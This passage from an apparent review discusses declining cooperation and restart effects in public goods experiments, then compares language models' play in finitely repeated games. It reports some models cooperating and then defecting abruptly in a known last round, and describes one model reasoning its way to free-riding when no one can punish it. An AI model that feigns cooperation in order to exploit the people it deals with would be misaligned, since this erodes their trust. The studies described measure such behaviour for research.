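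Other people's choices therefore obscure the lesson, and more so in some games than in others. Burton-Chellew and West measure how much influence players have over their own earnings. For a group of N players and a return r below 1, it is

influence = (1 − r) / [(1 − r) + r(N − 1)]

Influence is the most a player can lose by contributing, divided by the sum of that loss and the most the player can gain from everyone else. For four players and a return of 0.4, influence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%.

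Burton-Chellew and West had 216 participants put coins into a virtual "black box" for 16 rounds to see how people behave when they can learn only from their earnings. Participants knew that the box applied a fixed formula with an element of chance, but not that they were playing a public goods game in which the "chance" was other people's contributions. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, influence was 43% and contributions fell from 46% to 15%. With twelve players, or a return of 0.8, influence was only 11 or 12% and contributions ended just above 50%.

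A population of payoff learners can produce the usual pattern, in which contributions start near half the endowment because people are guessing, then decline gradually with no special drop in the last round. Contributions can also stay flat if players can't easily detect that giving less earns them more. Across the 237 published games, contributions fell faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs, as this account predicts. Burton-Chellew and West also tried several models based on fairness or concern for the group, and none fitted as well. However, a comparison between studies cannot show what individual players were thinking. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) describes an experiment that also limited what players knew, but concludes that simple learning cannot generate the usual pattern.

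### Earnings or other people's choices

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested the two explanations against each other in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They had 616 participants in Lausanne play nine rounds in fixed groups, using Fischbacher and Gächter's payoffs, and varied the feedback. People who saw only their own earnings reduced their contributions from 49% to 18%. Those who saw only the others' contributions went from 47% to 29%, a decline not significantly faster than among people who received no feedback.

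Other participants saw both their own earnings and what the other players gave, and their contributions fell faster than those of people who saw only what the other players gave. Anyone who fully understood the game could have calculated their earnings from those contributions, so showing the earnings should have made no difference. This is good evidence that many people were learning from what they earned. Disappointment may still have played a part, since a player with low earnings can infer that the others gave little.

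More broadly, researchers disagree about what counts as understanding the game. Fischbacher and Gächter began their experiment only after every student had correctly answered ten questions about the game, and took this to mean that the students understood it. In 2024 Wang and colleagues, who also required people to pass a quiz, reported that only 2.5 to 4% misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that in one of Wang and colleagues' two studies, 74% of those who had passed the quiz failed a different comprehension question.

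Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked participants in Lausanne whether someone who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should take the others' contributions into account. Only 25% correctly said no. A person can calculate the earnings in an example and still get this wrong, which may be why estimates of confusion differ so much.

This mistake also makes Fischbacher and Gächter's tables harder to interpret. A selfish student who believes that it pays to contribute when others do will fill in the table as a conditional cooperator would. Their simulations would still correctly describe how contributions fall, but the matching of others' contributions behind the decline could come partly from kindness and partly from error. Contributions to computers don't settle this either because, as Houser and Kurzban note, people might contribute to avoid looking greedy or to save the experimenter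 money.

### What should carry over to a new game

The two explanations differ most clearly in what they predict will happen after the decline. Someone who has learned that keeping tokens earns more should still know it in a new game with new partners. A conditional cooperator who gave 2 tokens because the others seemed likely to give 3 has learned only about those people. If a new game makes it seem likely again that others will give 10, the conditional cooperator's contribution should rise again.

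Some learning does seem to carry over. Burton-Chellew and Guérin had everyone play a round with computers before and after the main game, and average contributions fell from 41% to between 27% and 35%, depending on the feedback people had received. Contributions fell most among those who had seen their earnings. In Palfrey and Prisbrey's earlier experiment, inexperienced players were on average willing to contribute until keeping a token was worth 1.64 times what contributing it returned to them. That threshold fell to 1.40 in a second game with the same payoffs and a new group.

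But half of Fischbacher and Gächter's sessions began with the ten-round game, so those students filled in their tables after watching contributions fall. Their tables did not differ significantly from those of students who had not yet played. If the decline had mainly taught them to keep their tokens, they should have entered lower contributions. They seem to have remained about as willing to match others, and to have changed mainly their expectations of what others would do.

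Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the instructions, feedback and payoffs. Andreoni's earlier restart experiment is relevant because telling the same people that a new series is beginning can renew their expectations without erasing what they have learned.

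## What a restart does to cooperation

Andreoni ran the restart experiment at the University of Michigan in two sessions, each with 15 partners in one room and 20 strangers in the next. Everyone played in groups of five for ten rounds, and each player got 50 tokens a round. A token paid one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each of the five group members if the player contributed it.

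After round 10 of the second session, Andreoni unexpectedly told the subjects in both rooms that they had finished early and had time for ten more rounds. The partners would stay in the same groups and the strangers would keep changing groups. The budget covered only three more rounds, so he stopped play after round 13.

In round 11, after the restart, the partners' average contribution was only 0.2 tokens below their round 1 average, and 6 of the 15 gave exactly what they had given in round 1. The partners' contributions in rounds 12 and 13 were also close to those in rounds 2 and 3. The strangers' average rose from 9.9 tokens in round 10 to 14.5 in round 11, but fell to 5.3 by round 13.

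### What the rebound rules out

A restart leaves most of a player's situation alone. The payoffs are the same, partners face the same people, and everyone keeps their memory of the first ten rounds and any skill they have gained. The announcement changes how many rounds remain. It can also change what players expect of each other, since they all know that the others have heard it too. (With a language model, the experimenter also has to decide whether the earlier rounds stay in its context.)

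This is why the experiment is a good test of payoff learning. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose contributions fall only because people learn that keeping a token earns them more.
2. The announcement does not make them forget this, and it is still true.
3. They should therefore contribute about as little in round 11 as in round 10.
4. The partners returned to their round 1 contributions instead.
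5. So something besides payoff learning must have lowered their contributions.

Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. Andreoni acknowledges that people may learn that contributing doesn't pay in a last round without working out what backward induction implies for the rounds before it. They could then sensibly keep everything in round 10 and contribute again in round 11. More experience might remove the restart effect, but Andreoni cites a prisoner's dilemma experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played 25 ten-round games, each with a new partner, and the effect never disappeared. Step 4 is also open to doubt because the 15 partners made up only three groups.

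Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't explain why the partners started contributing again. A selfish partner in round 11 has a reason to encourage the others to contribute, because nine more rounds will follow. A conditional cooperator may expect the others to make a fresh start. The strangers' small and brief rebound suggests that staying with the same people matters, but either explanation is consistent with this.

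### The surprise in the first ten rounds

If people contribute strategically, partners should give more than strangers early on, and both should give nothing in round 10. Andreoni found the opposite in the two sessions combined:

| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 8 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners' average contribution (tokens) | 24.1 | 18.4 | 11.2 | 5.8 | 16.6 |
| Strangers' average contribution (tokens) | 25.4 | 23.1 | 19.7 | 12.2 | 20.7 |
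| Partners contributing nothing | 17% | 33% | 40% | 70% | 34% |
| Strangers contributing nothing | 15% | 15% | 25% | 43% | 21% |

Andreoni concluded that neither learning nor strategy could explain the decline. He suggested several alternatives, including that groups try to establish a norm of contributing and gradually fail. A restart would then give partners a chance to try again at the highest level they had reached, while strangers, who have less power to enforce a norm, would mostly ignore the restart.

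The case against strategy depends on strangers having given more, and the evidence that they did is weak. Andreoni's statistical test treated every choice as independent, although each person made ten. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2005) reanalysed the data in *Testing static game theory with dynamic experiments*, using a method that allows for repeated choices by the same person. They found no significant difference overall, but in round 10 strangers were 17 percentage points more likely to contribute something.

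Croson (1996), in *Partners and strangers revisited*, repeated the experiment with 24 partners and 24 strangers in groups of four, and this time the partners contributed significantly more. Croson judged the results inconsistent with simple learning and, unlike Andreoni's, compatible with strategic play. Botelho and colleagues reanalysed these data and estimated that strangers were 42.5 percentage points less likely than partners to contribute anything.

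The two experiments do agree that cooperation rebounds much more among partners than among strangers after a restart. Andreoni and Croson (2008) plotted the two sets of results side by side in *Partners versus Strangers*. They also counted 13 comparisons of ordinary play, including their own. Partners gave more in five, strangers in four, and the other four showed no difference. Botelho and colleagues dispute some of these classifications, but reclassifying them would not produce a consistent pattern.

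The strangers may not have seen each round as a separate game, either. Andreoni's instructions told them that the chance of meeting anyone more than once was very small. But each stranger played with four of the same 19 people in each of ten rounds, and so met each of them about twice on average. Botelho and colleagues tested whether repeat meetings matter by having 180 students play in pairs. Some knew that they would never meet the same person twice, while others were paired at random within a session of 6 to 16 people. The students with the guarantee were an estimated 30 percentage points more likely to contribute nothing, a difference that fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Some people in an ordinary strangers design may therefore be trying to influence others, which could explain part of the strangers' own rebound.

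### What people expect after a restart

If a restart works by renewing expectations, people should predict higher contributions after the announcement. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, tested this with 188 people in groups of four, who could contribute up to ten tokens a round. There were two restarts, after rounds 10 and 15. The experiment had four conditions, because Chaudhuri ran both a partners and a strangers design and in each asked only some of the players to predict the others' average contribution. Those players earned more for accurate predictions. Average contributions were:

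| Condition | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 11 | Round 15 | Round 16 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners, no predictions | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| Partners, predictions | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Strangers, no predictions | 4.3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Strangers, predictions | 3.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Both restarts significantly raised contributions among partners, whether or not they made predictions, but neither did so among strangers. Partners who made no predictions gave more after each restart than they had in round 1, which is hard to explain if they had learned over ten rounds to keep their tokens.

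Expectations moved in the same direction. Partners predicted an average of 5.1 tokens in round 1, 3.4 in round 10 and 4.3 in round 11. Strangers' predictions hardly changed at the first restart, from 3.77 to 3.82. The partners' predictions rose by 0.9 tokens and their contributions by 1.3, so renewed expectations could account for about two-thirds of the rebound if people matched every extra token they expected. If people matched only about 0.43 of each token, as Fischbacher and Gächter estimate, the share would be less than a third. The rest may come from having more rounds to influence the others, though these are small differences between noisy averages.

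Asking for predictions also seems to have changed the behaviour that Chaudhuri wanted to explain. At the first restart, contributions rose by 4.5 tokens among partners who made no predictions, more than three times the rise among those who did. The expectations of the partners who made no predictions are unknown, and may have risen much more than those of the partners who did.

### Why a selfish player would start again

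Ambrus and Pathak (2010), in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, explain both the decline and the restart with a model in which nobody is confused. Some players are selfish and care only about their own earnings. Others are reciprocal and aim for a contribution that depends on what others have given and are expected to give now. Everyone knows who is selfish, unlike in the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues, where a selfish player has to hide it. Selfish players contribute early because reciprocal players will respond.

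In a simplified example, one selfish and three reciprocal players each receive 0.4 for every token anyone in the group contributes. After the first round, each reciprocal player contributes the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round. Suppose the selfish player contributes one extra token, at a net cost of 0.6.

In the next round, the average that each reciprocal player is copying has risen by a third of a token, so the three of them together give one token more. A round later, each is copying two reciprocal players who gave a third of a token more, and together they give an extra two-thirds. The effect continues to shrink in this way. The selfish player gets back 0.4 of every extra token:

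| Rounds still to come | Extra tokens from the others | Return to the selfish player | Worth the cost of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | No |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 9 | 2.92 | 1.17 | Yes |

In a ten-round game, the selfish player contributes through round 8 and then stops. The reciprocal players give less in round 10 because they copy a lower average. If the experimenter then announces ten more rounds, the selfish player starts contributing again in round 11 because nine rounds still follow it. In Ambrus and Pathak's full model, reciprocal players also respond to what they expect in the current round, so their contributions can recover at the same time as the selfish player's. If everyone treats the restart as a new game, contributions return to their starting level.

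The model requires reciprocal players to respond even to people they know are selfish. This is a strong assumption, because people may reciprocate only when they believe the other person meant well. To test it, Ambrus and Pathak had people exchange gifts in pairs, then classified those who returned least as selfish and those who returned most as reciprocal. They put these people in groups of four and showed them how the other members had responded to gifts. On average, selfish players contributed 7.2 of their 20 tokens in groups with three reciprocal players, and 4.8 in groups with only one. They also stopped contributing earlier than reciprocal players, as the model implies, after round 5.2 on average compared with round 7.4 for reciprocal players.

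In other sessions, people played six sets of ten rounds. After each set, a group had a 25% chance of staying together for the next, and everyone knew this. Participants had played at least 40 rounds before the last two chances to restart. In one session, all 16 people whose groups stayed together had contributed nothing in the round before the restart, and they gave an average of 10.9 tokens in the round after it. This is strong evidence that experience does not remove the restart effect.

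Ambrus and Pathak also asked some participants to forecast what the others would give. Experienced players whose groups had just restarted predicted averages of 10.9 tokens in the first round, 7.1 in the fifth and 2.2 in the tenth. The actual averages were 10.4, 4.8 and 1.6. Of these 16 people, 11 predicted that nobody else would contribute in the last round, so they weren't expecting cooperation to last this time. Yet all 11 contributed in the first round, giving more than half their tokens on average.

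It is less certain whether contributing raised a player's earnings. In restarted groups, people gave 0.73 tokens more in the second round for each extra token in the others' first-round average. One extra token from one player would therefore lead the other three to give about 0.73 tokens more in total, which would return only 0.29 to that player. Ambrus and Pathak acknowledge that the rest of the 0.6 needed to break even would have to come from later rounds, and that they could not estimate those effects. The 0.73 estimate may also be too high, because members of a restarted group share a history. In new groups, where the first-round average depends on chance, the estimate was 0.31.

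### Self-interest, confusion or altruism

Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, reproduced the restart effect but found that it disappeared when players could not see each other's contributions and so could not influence each other. The effect still occurred when people knowingly played with computers programmed to reproduce human decisions. Burton-Chellew concluded that a mixture of self-interest and mistaken beliefs about the payoffs, rather than altruism, explains the effect.

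The first result is good evidence that influence matters, and it fits Ambrus and Pathak's explanation, but it doesn't show that reciprocal players are absent. Hiding contributions removes selfish players' strategic motive to contribute, but it probably also lowers what reciprocal players expect from them, which gives reciprocal players good reason to contribute less too.

The computer result is harder to explain if players understand the game, because giving tokens to a computer helps nobody and cannot encourage it to give more when its decisions are fixed. Burton-Chellew's earlier version of the paper reports that contributions could rise towards the end of a game if the computers' contributions followed a suitable pattern. People seem to copy the others even when copying has no purpose, perhaps because they wrongly believe that the best contribution depends on what others give. This weakens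 the inference from Andreoni's experiment, because people who never understood the payoffs could also contribute a lot again after a restart.

The dispute over how many players are confused is also relevant to this reading, although Wang, Li and colleagues wrote *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* in response to an earlier experiment by Burton-Chellew and two colleagues, not to the restart study. After Strømland and colleagues criticised them, Wang and colleagues replied that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports a more direct test. The experimenters told some people which strategies would maximise their own income and the group's, and this had no significant effect on contributions or beliefs in a repeated game. If most contributions were due to mistakes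 about the payoffs, people given this information should have contributed less, unless they didn't take it in.

### Restarts over five years

Laboratory restarts come after less than an hour of play, but *Punctuated decline of human cooperation* (Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas, 2026) followed 7,108 borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. They took out loans in groups, usually of five, and repaid them monthly. If a group failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future loans, so each had an incentive to pay less and let the others cover the difference. A group that repaid could take out another loan, which restarted the game with mostly the same members.

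Repayments fell during each loan and recovered at the start of the next. Among groups that continued, the share of the scheduled payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month, then rose by 4.24 points at a restart. The rebounds grew larger with each new loan, but repayments also fell faster afterward. The pattern held among the 197 groups that received five loans, so it did not arise merely because the lender dropped groups that failed to repay.

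Sabin and colleagues argue that neither learning nor strategy was the main cause. If borrowers were learning about the loan or the other members, those lessons should have accumulated from one loan to the next. The lender set no limit on the number of loans, so borrowers could not reason backwards from a known last one. A borrower who planned to cheat would also have done better to keep the money immediately than to make several payments and lose access to credit anyway. Repayments often rose in the last months of a loan, whereas an end-game effect would have lowered them.

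They attribute this to fading motivation. In interviews, borrowers described members who had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Brandts, Rott and Solà (2015), in *Not just like starting over*, likewise suggest that a landmark such as a new week or season can feel like a new beginning. However, the lender's staff reminded borrowers of their responsibilities before every new loan, so the reminders may have contributed as much to the rebound as the restart did.

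Announcing a restart may restore people's motivation, as well as changing their expectations and the number of rounds left. Andreoni's partners had been playing for under an hour and may not have tired much. Over longer periods, though, cooperation could rebound because people have regained the will to cooperate, even if they expect nothing new from the others and don't plan to influence them.

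## Do language models defect in a known last round?

Some language models defect in a known last round, and they do so more abruptly than people. The clearest evidence comes from Affonso's experiments of April 2026, in which the prompt stated both the current round and the total, so a model could identify round 10 of 10 as the last without counting or guessing.

The results pool ten cooperation games, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other and a set of fixed computer strategies. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger, always defecting and choosing at random. Affonso measures the end-game effect as the cooperation rate in round 10 minus the rate in round 9. Cooperation rates for nine of the 25 models were:

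| Model | Games | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 7 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 79% | 72% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 75% | 63% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 76% | 69% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 74% | 63% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 87% | 66% | 59% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 90% | 57% | 49% | 47% | 1% |
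| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 63% | 41% | 36% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 616 | 13% | 7% | 4% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Affonso calls a model a terminal cooperator if it still cooperates in more than half of its last rounds, as Claude Opus 4.6 does. A strategic exploiter, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperates more than half the time in round 9 and less than 10% of the time in round 10. An unconditional defector, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperates less than 20% of the time in every round.

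These cut-offs miss some clear end-game effects. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro practically stopped cooperating in round 10, but they don't count as strategic exploiters because their cooperation rates were already below 50% in round 9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated about half as often in round 10 as in round 9, which fits none of the three types. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, showed no drop, so the end-game effect can disappear between versions of a model.

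The larger models played few games, and only one for each combination of game and opponent. (Affonso's supplement gives seven games per model in one place, but the published percentages only make sense with the numbers in the table.) The small samples matter less for the biggest drops. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none in round 10. If its true rate in round 10 were 5%, it would defect in all 61 games only about 4% of the time. The small samples matter more for the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which is only a handful of games.

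### Where the drop comes from

The fixed strategies used as opponents, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, ignore how many rounds remain, so they don't start defecting because the game is about to end. Gemini 3 Pro's drop from 54% cooperation to zero in a single round therefore cannot be a response to a sudden wave of defections. A gradual loss of coherence doesn't explain the drop either, because the model cooperates as often in round 9 as in round 8 and then never in round 10. It must be responding to something about the last round itself.

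Cooperation in the earlier rounds depends heavily on the opponents. Every Claude model in the table cooperated in all of its first rounds, then in about 70% of its second rounds, after some opponents had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time when its opponent had cooperated in the previous round and 4.5% of the time when its opponent had defected. Many of its last-round defections were therefore probably responses to opponents that were already defecting, and the 57% figure is weak evidence of how it treats a partner who has cooperated throughout. Splitting the round 10 choices by the opponent's previous move would show how many of the defections were such responses.

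Comparing only the last two rounds can also miss an end-game effect that starts earlier. Cooperation by Opus 4.6 fell from 72% in round 7 to 57% in round 10, but most of that fall came before round 9, and Affonso's measure shows a rise of one percentage point. People's cooperation typically declines over the last three or four rounds. The fall in Opus 4.6 could be a mild version of that decline, or only a reaction to its opponents' defections.

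Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, since their written reasoning refers to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. He acknowledges that they may instead not apply backward induction to these choices. Under either explanation, the models would reciprocate until the end.

The measure can't show whether a known last round makes GPT-5 Nano defect, because the model hardly ever cooperates anyway. Its play matches what full backward induction prescribes for a game of known length, but it would look the same if the model treated each round as a separate game and ignored the future. A random ending with a high chance of continuing could help tell these explanations apart, because backward induction would have no last round to start from.

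### One step of reasoning, or a rule

Affonso interprets Gemini 3 Pro's play as the reputation building described by Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player imitates a cooperator for as long as it benefits from doing so. As further evidence, he notes that the Gemini 3 models write about trust and reputation through round 9, then switch to writing about defection in round 10.

The choices themselves require much less, since defecting only in round 10 takes a single step of backward induction. A second step would rule out cooperation in round 9 as well, but Gemini 3 Pro's choices show no sign of it. Its cooperation rate was 54% in both round 8 and round 9.

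Stopping after one step is not necessarily a mistake. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who first defects against tit-for-tat in round 10 earns 32 points, while one who starts in round 9 or never defects earns 30. A selfish player who believes its partner is simply reciprocating should therefore defect only in round 10, as Gemini 3 Pro did. Such a player has no reputation to protect in Kreps and colleagues' sense, because tit-for-tat forms no beliefs about who is selfish. To build a reputation, a player must also believe that its partner is trying to work out what kind of player it faces and would behave differently if it knew. The cooperation rates don't show that Gemini 3 Pro took this into account.

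A model could produce the same curve by following a learned rule about last rounds, without any calculation. The change in vocabulary doesn't show which it is doing, since a model following the rule would presumably also write about defecting when it defects, and the written reasoning may not show what caused the choice. Better tests would be to change the payoffs so that defecting at the end no longer raises a player's score, or to change the announced length and see whether the drop moves with it. Affonso's round-by-round analysis covers only ten-round games, so it cannot show whether the models were responding to the last round or to the tenth.

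### Random endings

A model that reasons about the horizon should also respond when the end is random. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, ran tournaments in which each round of a prisoner's dilemma had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. The prompt included this chance and an instruction to maximise total score. The models played each other and ten fixed strategies, and after each of five phases the more successful players increased in number.

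The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, so cooperation can be worthwhile for a selfish player when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to explain each move and checked a sample of the explanations for references to the remaining rounds or the chance of ending:

| Chance of ending | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Google explanations mentioning the horizon | OpenAI explanations mentioning the horizon |
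|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 65% (696 of 1,077) | 58% (380 of 652) |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 55% (120 of 218) | 43% (55 of 129) |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 99% (146 of 148) | 30% (3 of 10) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's play roughly matched the theory. After a round in which both players had cooperated, it cooperated again 99% of the time when the game had a 10% chance of ending, and 98% of the time when the chance was 25%. When the chance was 75%, it hardly cooperated at all. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the change is too large to be explained by which opponents the model happened to face.

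GPT-4o mini cooperated more often when games were likely to end sooner, probably because more of its choices were opening moves. Games with a 75% chance of ending after each round last only 1.3 rounds on average, and GPT-4o mini usually opens by cooperating and defects mainly after the other player has defected. In longer games, it faced more defections. The tournament therefore shows that the model did not adjust its play to the chance of ending, but not that a shorter future made it more cooperative.

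The figures on how often the models mentioned the horizon are weaker. OpenAI's 30% at the shortest horizon represents only three of ten explanations, because GPT-4o mini soon died out in that tournament and made only 194 choices. Two other language models classified the explanations, and the table counts only the cases where they agreed. Elsewhere Payne and Alloui-Cros put the overall rates at about 95% for Google's models and 76% for OpenAI's, well above the 70% and 58% that their breakdown by tournament implies. Google's rate probably does jump at the shortest horizon, but the exact levels are uncertain.

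Models also sometimes mention the horizon and cooperate anyway. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of ending, then cooperated to build trust in case the game continued. Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the horizon and still cooperated in only one of the 146 sampled cases. In that case it miscalculated the expected length of the game as four rounds, which would have been right for a 25% chance of ending, and argued that a game of that length made cooperation worthwhile. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the error as a sign that the written reasoning shaped the choice. The wrong move does follow from the wrong number, but this is only one example.

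None of these games had a known last round, so they cannot test for an end-game effect. But they show that by 2025 at least one model could adjust its cooperation to a stated horizon other than the textbook ten rounds. This makes it more plausible that the later Gemini models were also reasoning about the horizon in Affonso's games, although Gemini 2.5 Flash is a different model.

### The same game in different words

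Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, put language models through Dal Bó's experiment on fixed and random endings. Some games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds. Others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same lengths on average. Six models took part, and their average cooperation over all rounds can be compared with that of Dal Bó's students:

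| Player | Fixed: 1 round | Fixed: 2 rounds | Fixed: 4 rounds | Random: 0 | Random: 0.5 | Random: 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 10% | 10% | 21% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Six models together | 16% | 21% | 24% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 38% | 47% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 25% | 31% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 38% | 41% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
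| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 25% | 21% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 9% | 4% |

A game that lasts one round is the same as a game with no chance of continuing after the first round. The students treated them alike, cooperating in 10% and 9% of cases. The models cooperated twice as often when the experimenters described the single round as a game with a random ending. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording that refers to the future encourages models to cooperate, even when no more rounds can follow.

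That conclusion is too general, because the whole difference comes from the two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 38% of single rounds when told there would be one round, and in all of them when told the chance of another was zero. The four non-Claude models cooperated in about 9% of cases under either wording. In a model this sensitive to wording, an end-game effect could appear or disappear depending on how the prompt announces the end.

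These averages don't isolate the last round of the longer games, but the one-round game is a known last round, with no earlier play to react to. DeepSeek-R1 and o1, which were trained to reason at length before answering, never cooperated in it. They rarely cooperated in the longer games either, so their cooperation had little room to fall at the end. GPT-4o cooperated more the longer the fixed game was, as a player would if it valued the remaining rounds. Each model made only 32 choices in the one-round games, so this pattern is only suggestive.

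The prompt is another reason for caution. It told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate recruited for a research project, and it followed the original instructions closely. This makes the comparison with people fairer, but it may also lead a model to imitate a student in such an experiment. A model that recognises the study may reproduce the published results.

### Groups of agents

In a public goods game, a late collapse is easier to confuse with the ordinary decline in contributions. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play ten rounds and told them the length in advance. Each agent could contribute 10 tokens or keep them. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided the result equally. At the highest setting, an agent lost only a third of a token by contributing. GPT-4o,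 Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large each played six to ten times per setting, in English and in Vietnamese, with instructions that described some agents as cooperative and others as selfish.

Huynh and colleagues found that between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at the start, but cooperation had collapsed by the final rounds. The agents' choices also became more alike as cooperation fell. The researchers conclude that the agents moved together towards defection instead of behaving chaotically, which they describe as an end-game pattern.

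But agents' choices become more alike whenever contributions approach zero, whatever the reason. If three agents each contribute independently with a probability of 50%, all three will make the same choice in 25% of rounds. If the probability falls to 10%, they will agree in 73% of rounds (0.1³ + 0.9³) without any coordination. The growing agreement is evidence against one form of coherence decay, in which agents lose track of the game and choose at random. It doesn't show, however, whether agents are counting the remaining rounds or have stopped contributing because they saw others free-ride.

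The timing supports the second possibility, at least for much of the decline. Contributions started to fall in the early rounds, and fell especially steeply in Vietnamese, although the stated number of rounds was the same as in the other languages. Agents with selfish instructions agreed on almost everything soon after the first round, which has nothing to do with the end of the game. An end-game effect would be an additional fall in the last round or two. To detect it, the experimenters would have needed groups whose games ended later or at random, as Anderson and colleagues had in their experiment with students.

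*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) seems to provide a counterexample. Seven agents at a time played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without these powers. The reasoning model o3-mini, at its low and medium settings, contributed a nearly constant amount from beginning to end, for example 10 tokens a round.

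The prompts gave the number of the current round but not the total, so the agents had no known last round to respond to. The results are therefore not evidence that o3-mini, whose contributions stayed flat, would ignore an announced end, or that o1-mini, whose contributions fell to zero, was using an end-game strategy. In one explanation, o1-mini reasoned that the others were giving around 10 tokens, that nobody could punish it, and that contributing nothing would earn it the most, which is a reason to free-ride in any round. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found that Llama 3.3 70B raised its contributions and averaged almost 19 of 20 tokens, so playing for many rounds does not by itself make agents stop contributing.

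### How the models compare with people

Affonso's table shows an unmistakable end-game effect in Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1, and a substantial one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Affonso also reports a sharp final fall in cooperation for Gemini 3 Flash, a gradual decline for GPT-4o mini and a flat rate for DeepSeek-R1. Knowing which company made a model doesn't help much in predicting how its next version will behave. Over all rounds, cooperation among OpenAI's smallest models fell from 50% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3.

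Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation drops suddenly while human cooperation declines gradually, partly because the human averages combine people with different thresholds, whereas all of Gemini 3 Pro's games come from the same model. A single person is a better comparison, and Gemini 3 Pro plays much like someone who has settled on cooperating with reciprocators until the last round.

Claude Opus 4.6 also resembles the human players whom Mao and colleagues identified as resilient cooperators. The model similarly answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. However, these people kept to their policy after it had reduced their payoffs, while Opus 4.6 had no experience of such losses.

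The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro also leaves out the effect of experience. People often need many games to settle on a threshold, but Gemini 3 Pro defected in round 10 without any previous games to learn from. Its fixed opponents never defected just because the end was near, so it had no reason to defect a round earlier. To find out whether its cooperation would unravel, an experimenter would have to let it play many games against opponents that also anticipate the end, and keep the record of those games in its context.

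## Flat contributions and remembered endings in language models

Affonso's results did not show whether Gemini 3 Pro derived its last-round defection from the payoffs or followed a remembered rule. A study from August 2026 tested small models with downloadable weights, using payoffs that no longer rewarded defecting at the end. It found, as Teo had in June, that most such models do not lower their contributions from round to round as people do.

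### Contributions that stay flat or rise

Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (0.5B to 32B). Agents in fixed groups of four played the public goods game for ten rounds with Fischbacher and Gächter's payoffs. Besides size, Teo varied the temperature (how randomly a model picks its words), the precision of the stored weights, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model had been trained to follow instructions. Teo ran 24 groups for each of the 360 combinations.

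Teo compared the models with published data on 96 people in St. Gallen, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average trend was upward at every model size. The trend in the table averages over all the other settings, but the last column covers only instruction-trained models with a neutral prompt.

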